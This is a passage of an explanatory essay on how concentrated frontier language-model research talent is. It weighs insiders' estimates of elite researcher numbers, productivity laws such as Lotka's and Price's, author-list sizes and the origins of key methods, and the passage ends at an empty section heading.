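# How few researchers drive frontier language-model progress, and what follows from it

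## What does it mean to say that a few people drive progress?

People in the AI industry often say that a small number of researchers produce most of the advances in large language models. A large language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. A 2025 Reuters report, carried by the Gulf Times, cited estimates that there are between a few dozen and around a thousand of these elite researchers. The companies call them "ICs", or individual contributors, meaning people who do technical work themselves instead of managing others.

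The claim is about people, and it is easy to confuse with two more familiar complaints about AI. Only a few companies train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and only a few own enough specialised chips to do it. Either of those facts could change while progress still depended on just a few people. For example, Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, recruited 20 OpenAI employees for a rival start-up before announcing it, which added a company to the industry without enlarging the pool of researchers.

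### How a frontier model gets made

Frontier labs, the companies and institutes that train these models, rarely describe the whole process. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, gives an unusually full account of the process for six open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download).

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the right answer more likely. The largest K2-Horizon model, with about 375 billion parameters, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Because pretraining takes most of the computing power, the team settled the main choices beforehand with small-scale experiments. For example, it fitted a rule for how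 learning rates should change with model size, and it chose the mix of data by predicting the test scores each mix would give at full scale. In a shorter stage that the team calls mid-training, it then trained the model in the same way on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text and taught it to handle much longer documents.

Post-training shapes the pretrained model's skills and behaviour. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions. In this method, the model attempts a task, such as finding something with a search engine, a checker scores the outcome, and an update to the model makes successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the specialists' parameters into one model, which took a few minutes, and trained it on worked demonstrations to fix the remaining weaknesses. All of this took about 13 days.

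Evaluation and infrastructure work run alongside. Evaluation means testing the model at every stage, to track progress and to catch abilities that have got worse. Infrastructure is the software that spreads training over many chips and keeps it running, and it fails in ways that published papers rarely mention. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account by Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, describes loss spikes, debugging at 2 a.m. and a run that the team restarted after a trillion tokens.

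Roughly speaking, researchers propose changes and design the experiments that test them, while engineers build the data pipelines, the training software and the tests. Technical leads decide which changes go into the big training run. Managers keep the team focused on one goal and stop the rest of the company from distracting it. The mix of roles depends on how much of the work is new. Nathan Lambert describes one case in *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects. Tülu 3, a post-training project at the non-profit institute Ai2, had more than 20 authors and leaned toward researchers, because most of its techniques were unknown when it began. Lambert thinks two to four focused engineers could apply similar methods afterwards.

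Labs can split much of the work among many people. Lambert gives gathering data and writing evaluations as examples, and a later Interconnects piece on post-training adds training specialist models, which separate teams can do in parallel. But Lambert sees no way to divide up the final decisions on a pretraining run's architecture and data. A lab makes only a few such runs a year, and every improvement has to fit into one of them.

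Lambert also names computing power, ahead of people, as the biggest bottleneck on these projects. This makes it harder to judge talent from results, since a researcher with thousands of chips will look more productive than an equally good one with eight. Unequal access to chips may therefore make talent look more concentrated than it is.

### Four claims that share one sentence

"A few people drive progress" can mean any of these:

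- Few people originate the key ideas.
- Few people can lead a large training run.
- Few people would slow progress if they left.
- Few people believed in the approach early and set its course.

The people who originate ideas and the people who lead a training run can be different. Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design under nearly all of today's language models. The K2-Horizon team credits Shazeer's papers for two further parts of its architecture, including the "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the network. Shazeer's ideas therefore matter a great deal to K2-Horizon, but Shazeer is not on the project's contributor list and did not lead the run. The list shows that Mikhail Yurochkin led the data work for pretraining and mid-training. Someone in that position can make a run succeed largely with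 other people's inventions, though the K2-Horizon team also added several of its own.

Being hard to replace is also different from inventing ideas or leading runs. A lab can still use a published idea after its author leaves. It may be hurt more by losing an engineer who alone understands a fragile piece of software, or someone with the patience to keep running data experiments, which Lambert ranks as the second bottleneck after computing power, even if neither has invented anything. A celebrated run leader with a good deputy may be easy to replace.

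Early belief is mostly a matter of timing and backing. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's advances in mathematical and scientific reasoning, told Reuters that OpenAI did not make the highest-paying offer available in 2023. Brown accepted it because the company would commit people and computing power to the work. A bet like that can redirect a field, but once everyone else has followed, the person who made it may be no harder to replace than any other good researcher.

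The usual way of counting lists only individual contributors, which leaves out Murati. According to the Gulf Times report, Murati's reputation at OpenAI rested on management and execution. Yet 20 colleagues went with Murati to the new company.

A team's small size also doesn't prove that few people could do its work. Hugging Face estimates that pretraining a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, now needs perhaps two or three people with enough chips. That is the number of people one run requires, and it would be the same whether the world had ten such teams or ten thousand. The estimate also concerns a model that others had already built and documented, and Lambert puts the cost of pushing the frontier at ten times the cost of repeating well-documented work.

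### Measuring how unequal output is

The simplest measure is the top share, the fraction of a field's total output that comes from its most productive members. Nintil's *newton hypothesis*, a blog post on whether science depends on its top researchers, cites a 2014 study by John Ioannidis and colleagues. Of some 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011, 1% published every year, and that 1% wrote or co-wrote 40% of all papers and 87% of those with more than 1,000 citations. Papers usually have several authors, so many people outside the 1% will have worked on them too. The same post reports that in 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that output was unevenly distributed even among the staff of elite laboratories such as Los Alamos, so the pattern doesn't come only from mixing professionals with people who publish once and stop.

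Alfred Lotka began the mathematical study of such patterns in 1926. Lotka's law holds that the number of authors who write n papers is proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there should be 25 with two, 11 with three and 6 with four, and about 61% of all authors should have just one. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) reports that Lotka counted 6,891 chemists in an index of chemistry papers and 1,325 physicists in a historical table of important results. The best-fitting exponents were 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists, both close to 2.

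The fit is less impressive than it sounds because Lotka left out every chemist with more than 30 entries and every physicist with more than 17, where the numbers fluctuated too much. Bensman and Smolinsky calculate that this excluded about 17% of the chemists' output and 13% of the physicists', which is the most important part of the data for anyone studying a tiny elite. The most extreme case was the biochemist Emil Abderhalden, with 346 entries. Lotka had credited joint papers to the senior author alone, and he conceded in a footnote that totals like this were perhaps not one person's work. Crediting a model to the head of the team that trained it raises the same problem.

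Later tests gave mixed results. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) lists tests in which the law failed in medicine and the best-fitting exponent in information science was 3.5, which implies only about 9 authors with two papers for every 100 with one. Nicholls (1989), in *Bibliometric modeling processes and the empirical validity of Lotka's Law*, judged the tests mostly incomparable and inconclusive because their methods differed so much. Another criticism, in *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015), is that the law doesn't account for how a person's output rises and falls over time. A list of the most productive people in one period may be a poor guide to the next.

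Lotka's law describes how many people produce each amount of output. The other standard approach, according to *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012), is to rank people and measure how output falls with rank. If the person ranked r produces 1/r as much as the top person, the number of people who produce at least x is proportional to 1/x. The number who produce about x is then proportional to 1/x², which is Lotka's law.

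In a field of 1,000 people that follows this rule, total output is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.49, times the top person's output. Half of that is 3.74. The top 23 people together produce 3.73, so it takes 24 people to pass the halfway mark.

| Most productive members | Share of the field's output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 24 | 50% |
| 32 | 54% |
| 100 | 69% |

The table includes a row for 32 people because of Price's law. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed in 1963 that half of all scientific papers come from the square root of the number of authors, and the square root of 1,000 is about 32. The two answers are close because the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, where n is the number of people in the field, is roughly the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58, so it reaches half its final value after about 0.75 times the square root of n terms. In a field of 10,000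 people, this means 75 would produce half, compared with 100 under Price's law.

In a field of 1,000 people, nobody can produce more than 1,000 times the average, because that would be the field's entire output. The top person in the example produces about 134 times the average. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once wrote admiringly of "10,000x" researchers, which Reuters took to mean 10,000 times as effective as the average, but a field of 1,000 could not contain one by this measure.

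Price's law has fit the data less well than Lotka's. The 1985 paper *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's "square root law"* gave the conjecture a precise mathematical form and found no empirical support for it as a model of who publishes how much. The blog post *Price's law is not intensive* (2021) points out that the law is also logically inconsistent when fields are combined. If two identical fields each have 1,000 people, 32 of whom produce half the output, then 64 people produce half the output of the combined field, but the square root of 2,000 is only about 45. The rule of thumb that 20% of people do 80% of the work avoids this problem, because the percentage stays the same when identical fields are combined. The problem matters in practice for AI because nobody agrees on where the field ends. For the same work by the same people, Price's law gives very different sizes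 for the elite depending on whether "the field" means pretraining staff at frontier labs or everyone who publishes on machine learning.

### Why a large share can make little difference

Top shares measure credit for what happened. Whether progress depends on the people at the top is determined by their counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Suppose the leading researcher in the example owes most of that 13% to one discovery, which a rival would have made four months later. The researcher's share is still 13%, but the counterfactual contribution is four months' earlier use of the discovery, plus whatever the rival got done in the time saved.

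Near misses like this are common in the history of science. The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called them "multiples", meaning similar discoveries that scientists made independently, sometimes at almost the same moment and sometimes years apart. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 of them in 1922. Merton argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are looking at the problem, and noted that people had been rediscovering this idea for centuries. In a 1961 paper, quoted in the University of Turku blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton went further and argued that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so the ones with a single discoverer need explaining. Henry Cavendish is a favourite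 example, because many of Cavendish's findings stayed unknown after the scientist's death and other people made them again.

That is good evidence against the idea of an indispensable genius, but it doesn't show whether someone else would have made the same discovery two months or twenty years later. A list of multiples also can't show how many discoveries only one person was close to making. Merton's conditions fit published language-model research rather well, because thousands of people are working on the same problems with similar tools. They fit less well where a lab keeps its methods secret, because outsiders have less to build on.

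Of the four claims, the argument is strongest against the one that progress depends on a few originators of ideas, because other people can rediscover those ideas. It applies less to someone who can make a huge training run succeed, because no outsider will finish a lab's run for it. Even then, losing that person may hurt the company far more than the field if a competitor's run succeeds a few months later. High pay for star researchers is therefore weak evidence that the field's progress depends on them. Reuters heard of packages worth $20 million a year at Google DeepMind, and a company could sensibly pay that just to get a result before its rivals do.

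## How few people do insiders say there are?

The range of a few dozen to around a thousand comes from eight people who spoke to Reuters for a report of 21 May 2025. The full text in the Gulf Times names none of them. Reuters also interviewed a dozen people with experience of recruiting AI researchers, and the two groups may overlap. The eight were counting individual contributors with so much influence on large language models that one of them could make or break a new model. Reuters presents this as a belief, and nobody in the report explains where the cut-off lies or how the eight got their number. The count could be a few dozen if it covers only the inventors of the main methods, or a thousand if it includes everyone a lab would hate to lose.

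The numbers also change as people repeat them. A repost of the same story, Reuters' *AI Giants Throw Millions at Rare 10,000x AI Talent* (2025), has a summary that changes "a few dozen" to "a dozen".

Other estimates come with more detail. Most of them count people who can train a model.

### People who can train a frontier model

Naveen Rao, who led generative AI at Databricks, has given two such estimates. Databricks is a data company that bought his start-up MosaicML for $1.3 billion in 2023. In March 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that there might be only a couple of hundred qualified people. According to an excerpt on Slashdot, he meant candidates who had trained large language models from scratch, or who could help solve hard problems such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The second group has no obvious boundary. About a week later in Fortune,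 Sloan (2024), in *'Craziest talent war I've ever seen'*, gave the same figure but with "and" in place of "or", which, taken literally, describes a smaller group.

The number in Rao's second estimate, from December 2024, came from the interviewer. In The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), the interviewer asked whether fewer than 1,000 researchers were capable of building a new frontier model. Rao answered "Yeah" and then explained why hiring was so fierce. Rao's earlier estimate of a couple of hundred is also under 1,000, so the two answers are consistent and are not evidence that the pool grew fivefold in nine months.

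Rao thought the pool was growing because more people were learning to build and manage the infrastructure, but that finding a top-tier researcher was like looking for LeBron James. Yet his most striking example of one person's value is a programmer of GPUs, the chips that train and run these models. This former colleague had moved to OpenAI, where every answer from a model ran through his code, and Rao put the saving at $4 billion. That sounds like infrastructure work. If so, counting only top-tier researchers would miss one of the most valuable people Rao could think of.

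Arthur Mensch, a researcher who co-founded and runs the Paris company Mistral AI, gave a more useful answer to TIME in May 2024. Asked what proportion of the people who know how to train such systems Mistral had hired, he said about 15 people, which was "maybe 10%" of those who knew how at the time. That implies a pool of about 150. Mensch warned that the pool's size is always hard to estimate, and the result depends heavily on his percentage. The same 15 hires would imply 300 people if they were 5% of the pool and 75 if they were 20%. But he knew whom he had hired, so at least the number of hires is reliable.

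In the spring of 2024, two people who had built and hired for companies that trained language models estimated the number of people at roughly 150 and 200. Their estimates are mild evidence that at most a few hundred people had hands-on experience of the work in 2023 and early 2024.

The later figures are less well supported. *Inside Silicon Valley's 'soup wars'* (Roytburg, 2025), a December 2025 Fortune article, reports that "industry insiders" estimate that fewer than 1,000 researchers can push the frontier "on their own". It doesn't name any of these insiders, and the number might be a new estimate or Rao's "Yeah" repeated at third hand. The words "on their own" make the claim much stranger, because teams build frontier models.

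Euronews wrote in May 2026 that "perhaps only a few hundred people" can build frontier systems at scale, again without giving a source. The article, Mealha's *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, then profiles five of the most sought-after people in the industry, all of whom have founded or co-founded companies: Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati, Alexandr Wang, Demis Hassabis and Andrej Karpathy. Mealha values Murati for attracting other researchers and Wang for knowing how to run the operation, so the profiles describe a different group from the individual contributors in the Reuters report.

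Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (August 2026) describes labs as hiring from "the same small pool of researchers" but gives no number. It reports a run of moves between labs, including Noam Shazeer's from Google to OpenAI. News of such moves doesn't show how large the pool is, though it makes the pool feel small because the same names keep turning up. A famous researcher who changes jobs three times produces three news stories whether 200 or 20,000 other people could do the work.

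Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in July 2025 that about 150 AI researchers with enough funding could probably create an OpenAI. He reasoned that OpenAI and DeepMind had each been about that size (Burleigh, 2025, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he's created more billionaires in his team*). His figure is the size of one sufficient team, not a world total, though it happens to match the pool that Mensch's answer implies.

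### Recruiters' lists in China

Recruiters in China have given some of the most specific numbers, which appear in a 2026 report by the technology outlet 36Kr that the financial news site Wallstreetcn republished as *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. A headhunter called York told 36Kr that only 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining. Someone in human resources at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, recalled that when the company began searching intensively for core researchers in 2024, its target list had no more than a few hundred names.

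York counted people who could lead a big training run, while ByteDance counted people it wanted to hire, who presumably included specialists in other parts of the work and excluded its own staff. ByteDance's list is the closest of these estimates to a census because it was compiled name by name, but neither the names nor the criteria are public.

Another headhunter in the report explains why such lists are hard to make. Recruitment sites list thousands of ordinary programmers, but a search for people who work on large models may turn up fewer than five. Recruiters therefore look for names in conference papers, public code on GitHub and technical posts on X, and they hang around university gates and conference parties. These methods find people who publish or who know others in the field, but they can easily miss an engineer whose best work is in a company's private code. Even an honest recruiter's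 list may therefore be too short.

36Kr also sorts the workforce into tiers, separated only by pay. The top tier is a few people in each company's model team. Below them, according to one headhunter, each large company has 10 to 20 stars whose moves the whole industry notices. The third tier is a few dozen exceptional new graduates per company, and the fourth is ordinary researchers, the largest group of full-time staff. "Elite" could mean the first tier or the first three, and the count would differ by a factor of ten or more.

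Headhunters trying to bring researchers home from the United States use a pitch that doesn't fit the smaller world estimates. They tell researchers at OpenAI that they may be one of several hundred top researchers there, but could run the whole effort at a big Chinese company. The number deserves little trust because it comes from a sales pitch, but the pitch wouldn't work on an OpenAI researcher who found "several hundred" absurd. If the number is even roughly right, one company employs as many top researchers as there are in the entire world by Euronews's estimate.

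### People who might find the next idea

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave what look like both the smallest and the largest estimates in a single interview with CNBC in August 2025. CNBC asked him how small the group of coveted researchers was and what they knew that others didn't. Altman said the bet is that a handful of algorithmic ideas remain on the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and that a "medium-sized handful of people" can figure them out (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*).

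He then said that far more people could do such work than most people think. Companies could probably find "many thousands" of them, and there were probably tens or hundreds of thousands in the world. Some companies, he said, had simply decided to go after "a few shiny names".

The two estimates can both be true. Perhaps 20 people will make the remaining discoveries, out of 100,000 who could have made them with the right job and enough chips. The first number is a forecast of how many people will get the credit, and the second is a guess about how many have the ability. The second matters more to whether progress depends on particular people, but it is also vaguer, since Altman moved from thousands to hundreds of thousands within one sentence.

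Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese lab DeepSeek, is also sceptical of a fixed elite. In a July 2024 interview, published in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the interviewer mentioned a common saying that the top 50 people in the field might not work for Chinese companies. Liang accepted that they might not be in China but thought DeepSeek could perhaps train such people itself. Asked about a remark that DeepSeek had hired "inscrutable wizards", he replied that there were no wizards and that the staff were mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students near the end of their degrees, and people a few years out of university. He also said that nobody on the team behind the V2 model had returned from overseas.

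DeepSeek's V2 introduced a new attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each token to the others. It needed only 5–13% as much memory as the usual design. The idea came from one young researcher, and a team then spent months getting it to work. This is decent evidence that people outside anyone's list of the top 50 researchers can produce an important idea. It doesn't show that many people can, since DeepSeek carefully selects the graduates it hires and only one of them had this idea.

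People can also join the elite quickly. ChinaTalk's editor quotes Noam Brown on Sholto Douglas, who was already regarded by insiders as one of the most important people behind Google's Gemini models after only a year and a half in the field. Sébastien Bubeck, who left Microsoft for OpenAI, told Reuters that talent was coming from all fields, including extraordinary mathematicians who wouldn't have come without the recent progress. The same Reuters report describes Zeki Data, a data firm that finds researchers nobody has noticed yet. A count of today's elite is therefore a poor guide to how many people could belong to it in two years.

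### People who believed early

In 2026 Altman recalled that about 50 skilled researchers had once believed in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He said about 45 of them joined OpenAI.

Altman told an earlier version of the story, without a head count, to Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator in a June 2025 conversation transcribed by The Singju Post. He said that 99% of the world had thought OpenAI's aim was crazy, but that the other 1% included plenty of smart people with nowhere else to go, so OpenAI could gather them in one place. He also remembered the company as eight people in a room and later 20, so many of the 45 must have arrived some time after the founding.

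In the same conversation, though, Altman said that DeepMind had seemed impossibly far ahead in 2015. It is hard to believe that a lab so far ahead in the pursuit of AGI employed no more than five skilled people who believed in it. The 50 was probably a way of saying how unfashionable the idea was. Even if it were exact, it would only count people who believed in the idea about a decade ago, and the idea has since attracted far more researchers.

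Leopold Aschenbrenner's "few hundred" is also a count of people who hold a certain belief. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to keep AI systems much smarter than humans under control. According to Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a set of university slides, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. In a long essay published two months later, he wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the AI labs, had "situational awareness", meaning that they grasped how soon AGI might arrive and what was at stake. Fortune (2025) notes that he counted himself among them. His count could include an investor who has never trained a model, and it would leave out many excellent engineers who expect slower progress.

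### The estimates side by side

The table sorts the estimates by the four meanings of "a few people drive progress". Some estimates fit more than one meaning. For example, the Reuters range mixes past contributions with the power to determine whether a future model succeeds or fails.

| Meaning | Number | Who counts | Speaker and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originate ideas | A "medium-sized handful" | People who will find the remaining ideas | Altman, August 2025 |
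| Originate ideas | Many thousands to hundreds of thousands | People capable of such work | Altman, August 2025 |
| Originate ideas | A few dozen to about 1,000 | Contributors with outsized influence on language models | Eight unnamed sources, May 2025 |
| Originate ideas | Fewer than 1,000 | Researchers able to push the frontier on their own | Unnamed insiders, December 2025 |
| Train or lead a run | About 150 (implied) | People who knew how to train such models | Mensch, May 2024 |
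| Train or lead a run | A couple of hundred | People who have trained a model from scratch or can solve hard problems | Rao, March 2024 |
| Train or lead a run | Under 1,000 | Researchers who can build a new frontier model | Rao, agreeing with an interviewer, December 2024 |
| Train or lead a run | About 150 | Researchers needed for one new lab | Huang, July 2025 |
| Train or lead a run | Perhaps a few hundred | People able to build frontier systems at scale | A journalist, May 2026 |
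| Train or lead a run | 200 | People in China able to lead large-scale pretraining | York, 2026 |
| Train or lead a run | A few hundred at most | Core researchers on a hiring list from 2024 | ByteDance recruiter, 2026 |
| Slow progress by leaving | 10–20 per large Chinese company | Stars whose moves the industry notices | Unnamed headhunter, 2026 |
| Believe early | About 50 | Skilled researchers who once believed in AGI | Altman, 2026 |
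| Believe early | A few hundred | People who grasp how soon AGI might come | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 |

The estimates vary mostly because they count different things. The two furthest apart in the table, a handful and hundreds of thousands, come from the same man and don't conflict. There are few estimates in the third sense, the number of people whose departure would slow progress. Insiders often imply that losing a few people would hurt, but none of them gives a number for the whole field. A LessWrong estimate of how many departures would halve progress is a rare attempt.

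Estimates of how many people can train a model still disagree. York's figure of 200 covers only people in China who can lead a training run, which is presumably a rarer skill than helping to build a frontier system. If York is right, many more than "a few hundred" people worldwide should be able to help build one, unless most of them are in China. Part of the difference from the 2024 estimates is due to growth since then, because every large run gives more people experience. Most of these numbers would fit a pool that grew from a few hundred in 2024 to more than a thousand by late 2026, but they are too imprecise to establish that this happened.

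The estimates also fit the number of jobs suspiciously well. Rao listed seven companies that Databricks constantly competed with for staff: OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. If each employed Huang's 150 researchers, the total would be 1,050, close to the top of the Reuters range. That may be a coincidence, but anyone who defines the elite as people who have already trained a frontier model will find few beyond those employed by companies with enough chips. Such a count measures past opportunity at least as much as talent, so Altman can believe in a pool a hundred times larger without contradicting it.

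### Who gains from a small number

Almost everyone who offers a low number has a reason to like it. Headhunters earn their living from scarcity. Rao was recruiting for Databricks and had sold a start-up full of top researchers, and in the interview with The Verge he defended the enormous prices that companies pay for such start-ups. Mensch was raising money for Mistral, and a company with a tenth of the world's experts is an attractive investment. Aschenbrenner went on to run a $1.5 billion hedge fund, whose clients are paying for foresight that few others have. Researchers benefit too. Some told Axios that they see less and less time to earn a premium for their expertise before AI systems automate more of the work.

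The people who say the pool is large also have motives. Altman mocked companies that chase big names while Meta was trying to hire his staff. Liang was building a lab out of young local graduates, so he had reason to say they were as good as anyone. Huang's motive is less obvious, but chipmakers benefit when investors believe that 150 people and a lot of money can make another OpenAI.

These doubts don't make the estimates false, but the ones made with money at stake or from a known starting number deserve more weight. ByteDance drew up its list to spend money on the people it named, so padding it or leaving out good candidates would have hurt the company. Mensch started from a known number of hires. A round number from an unnamed insider is very weak evidence by comparison, and several such numbers may be no better than one, since people in a small industry read the same articles and repeat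 the same figures to reporters.

Even a perfect head count would not show how much progress those people account for. If exactly 200 people could lead a frontier training run, they might account for 90% of progress or for 20%, depending on how much the thousands of other researchers and engineers contribute. Calculating the top group's share requires knowing how output is distributed across everyone, but these speakers only guessed at the group's size and did not measure anyone's output.

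## What do author lists, conference papers and staff numbers show?

Author lists are the best public record of who worked on a language model. They have grown far longer since 2017, which seems to count against the idea that a few dozen people do most of the work. But labs credit people for very different things, so a longer list doesn't always mean that more people made important contributions.

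### From 8 names to 3,295

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compares companies' contributions to AI research, and its references include full author lists for many early models. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer has 8 authors, OpenAI's GPT-3 paper has 31, and DeepMind's Gopher paper has 80. The number hasn't grown steadily, since Meta's 2023 LLaMA paper has only 14. The reference for OpenAI's GPT-4 report lists only "OpenAI" as the author, so it gives no count.

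*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the models of that name, puts all contributors in one undivided list. The list has 3,295 names, according to an Ars Technica story quoted in Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. The machine-learning researcher David Ha noticed that the first initials of the first 43 names contain a hidden message, so the names can't be ranked by contribution. Sholto Douglas, whom insiders regarded as one of the most important people behind Gemini, is listed in the same way as everyone else.

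Other teams list core contributors separately from the rest. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists 76 core contributors to Google's open-weight Gemma models and a longer list of other contributors. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 core contributors to a model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Both numbers fall within the insiders' estimates of a few dozen to a thousand, but each covers a single project. The core lists are also roughly alphabetical, so they don't show who led. The Qwen team singles out only Jin Xu, as corresponding author.

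DeepSeek divides credit by type of work. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) names 94 researchers and engineers before its alphabetical list reaches the letter S. It also names at least 18 data annotators, whom many labs would not credit as authors. The later reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keep the alphabetical order and star the names of people who had left. Six of the first 94 names on the V3.2 list are also starred.

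*DeepSeek-V4* lists 99 authors in its reference for Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The names are in roughly alphabetical order and stop at H. Wang, with no Xu, Yang or Zhang. The reference almost certainly cuts the list short, so 99 is a minimum.

| Model | Developer | Year | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google | 2017 | 8 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 31 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 2022 | 80 |
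| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 2022 | 22 |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 67 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 2022 | 19 |
| LLaMA | Meta | 2023 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Google | 2025 | 3,295 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 2025 | At least 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 2025 | At least 94 researchers and engineers, plus annotators |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | Alibaba | 2026 | 38 core contributors, plus others |
| Gemma 4 | Google | 2026 | 76 core contributors, plus others |

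Google and Meta followed different rules about whom to credit and were building different things, so the jump from 14 names to 3,295 doesn't show a 200-fold increase in the number of people a model needs. The sizes of the two core groups are the most informative figures because the teams themselves judged who was central, though nobody outside those teams knows how they drew the line.

### What the lists leave out

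A paper with few authors can depend on earlier work by many more. Chinchilla is a quarter the size of Gopher and has 22 authors, compared with Gopher's 80. Of the 22, 20 are on both papers. They presumably used a lot of the software and data that the larger group had built, so Chinchilla doesn't show that 22 people can make a frontier model from scratch. One of the 20 was Mistral's Arthur Mensch, whose answer to TIME implied a pool of about 150 people. Gopher and Chinchilla alone have 82 different authors, although many of them probably never learned to run the whole process.

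Noam Shazeer is not on the K2-Horizon author list, and such lists typically omit the people behind earlier ideas. Of the transformer's eight inventors, only Shazeer is an author of PaLM. Kaiming He is a more extreme case. He and several colleagues at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing developed residual learning, a way of training very deep networks. Their paper on it is the most cited of the century, according to a Nature count cited in a Washington Post article that 凤凰网 summarises in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Almost every generative AI model uses the paper's central idea, but Kaiming He is not an author of GPT-3, PaLM or LLaMA.

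Some recent contributors are missing too. DeepSeek's team introduced no new post-training algorithms for V4.1-Flash and credits essentially all of the post-training gains to better training tasks and environments. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains that, to build them, the team asked employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their ordinary work and send back records, including examples of failure. Software then turned these into new training tasks. Someone at a partner company who reported a useful failure may have improved the model without becoming an author. More importantly for measuring concentration, a study that counts only new algorithms would leave out all of this work.

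Author lists are better for tracing people than for counting them. Rewon Child is on OpenAI's GPT-3 list and Google's PaLM list. Myle Ott and Sam Shleifer are on the lists for Meta's OPT-175B and Gemini 2.5. Armand Joulin was an author of LLaMA at Meta and is a core contributor to Gemma 4. These overlaps are consistent with a small pool of people moving between the labs, but a few matches among thousands of names are weak evidence. A better test would be to calculate the fraction of people on each new list who had already worked on a rival's model.

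### Who came up with the methods?

To find out where the main methods came from, Cottier and colleagues took innovations from a survey of large language models and traced each one to the paper that first introduced it. They then checked which of the ten largest publicly documented models, as of June 2023, had used it. Their final list of 26 innovations includes the transformer and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training.

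Google, not counting DeepMind, originated 14 of the 26 innovations. OpenAI originated 5 and Meta 3, so three companies originated 85% of them. Weighting the innovations by use gives a similar result. Google's innovations appear 55 times across the ten models, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times.

The study ranks companies, but its references list individual authors, so they also give a rough estimate of the top researchers' share. Shazeer co-wrote the papers behind 9 of the 26 innovations. Łukasz Kaiser, another of the transformer's inventors, comes next with 5, and Quoc Le of Google has 4. At least one of Shazeer, Le and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the papers behind 15 of the 26, more than half.

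This apparently strong support for the insiders depends on giving every co-author full credit. Amodei's three innovations come from papers with 6, 10 and 31 authors. Dividing each paper's credit equally among its co-authors reduces Amodei's share from 12% to about 1% and Shazeer's from 35% to about 13%. Most of Shazeer's remaining share comes from two papers he wrote alone, one on a faster form of attention and one on a small change to the network's internal layers. Equal division is surely wrong too, since some authors do much more than others, but the references don't show which ones.

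The list also includes the original transformer paper three times, with the same weight as any other entry each time: for the general design, the version with separate parts for reading and writing text, and a way of marking word order. With only 26 innovations, choices like this can change the result a lot. Cottier and colleagues call their choices "somewhat arbitrary" and ask readers to treat this part of the study with particular caution.

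Some of their exclusions matter even more here. They left out innovations that came only from universities, such as Adam, a widely used algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters during training. They also left out GPT-4 because OpenAI had published too little about it. They dropped the technique of restarting a run from a saved copy to get past a spike in the training loss, because they suspected that many teams used it without reporting it. A run leader needs this kind of practical skill, but it is missing from the data because nobody could say who had started it.

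Tracing an idea to one paper was also sometimes hard. Several teams had used versions of "pre-normalization", which changes where in the network the model rescales its internal numbers. Papers credit different sources for it, and Cottier and colleagues chose the earliest use they could find in a transformer. Merton would have called this a multiple. A list that gives each idea one origin will make originators look rarer than they were.

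So the study is decent evidence that the published methods behind language models in 2023 came from a few companies, and that a few names recur on the papers describing them. It is much weaker evidence of how much any one person contributed, and it can't show who has driven progress since then.

### The much larger number who publish

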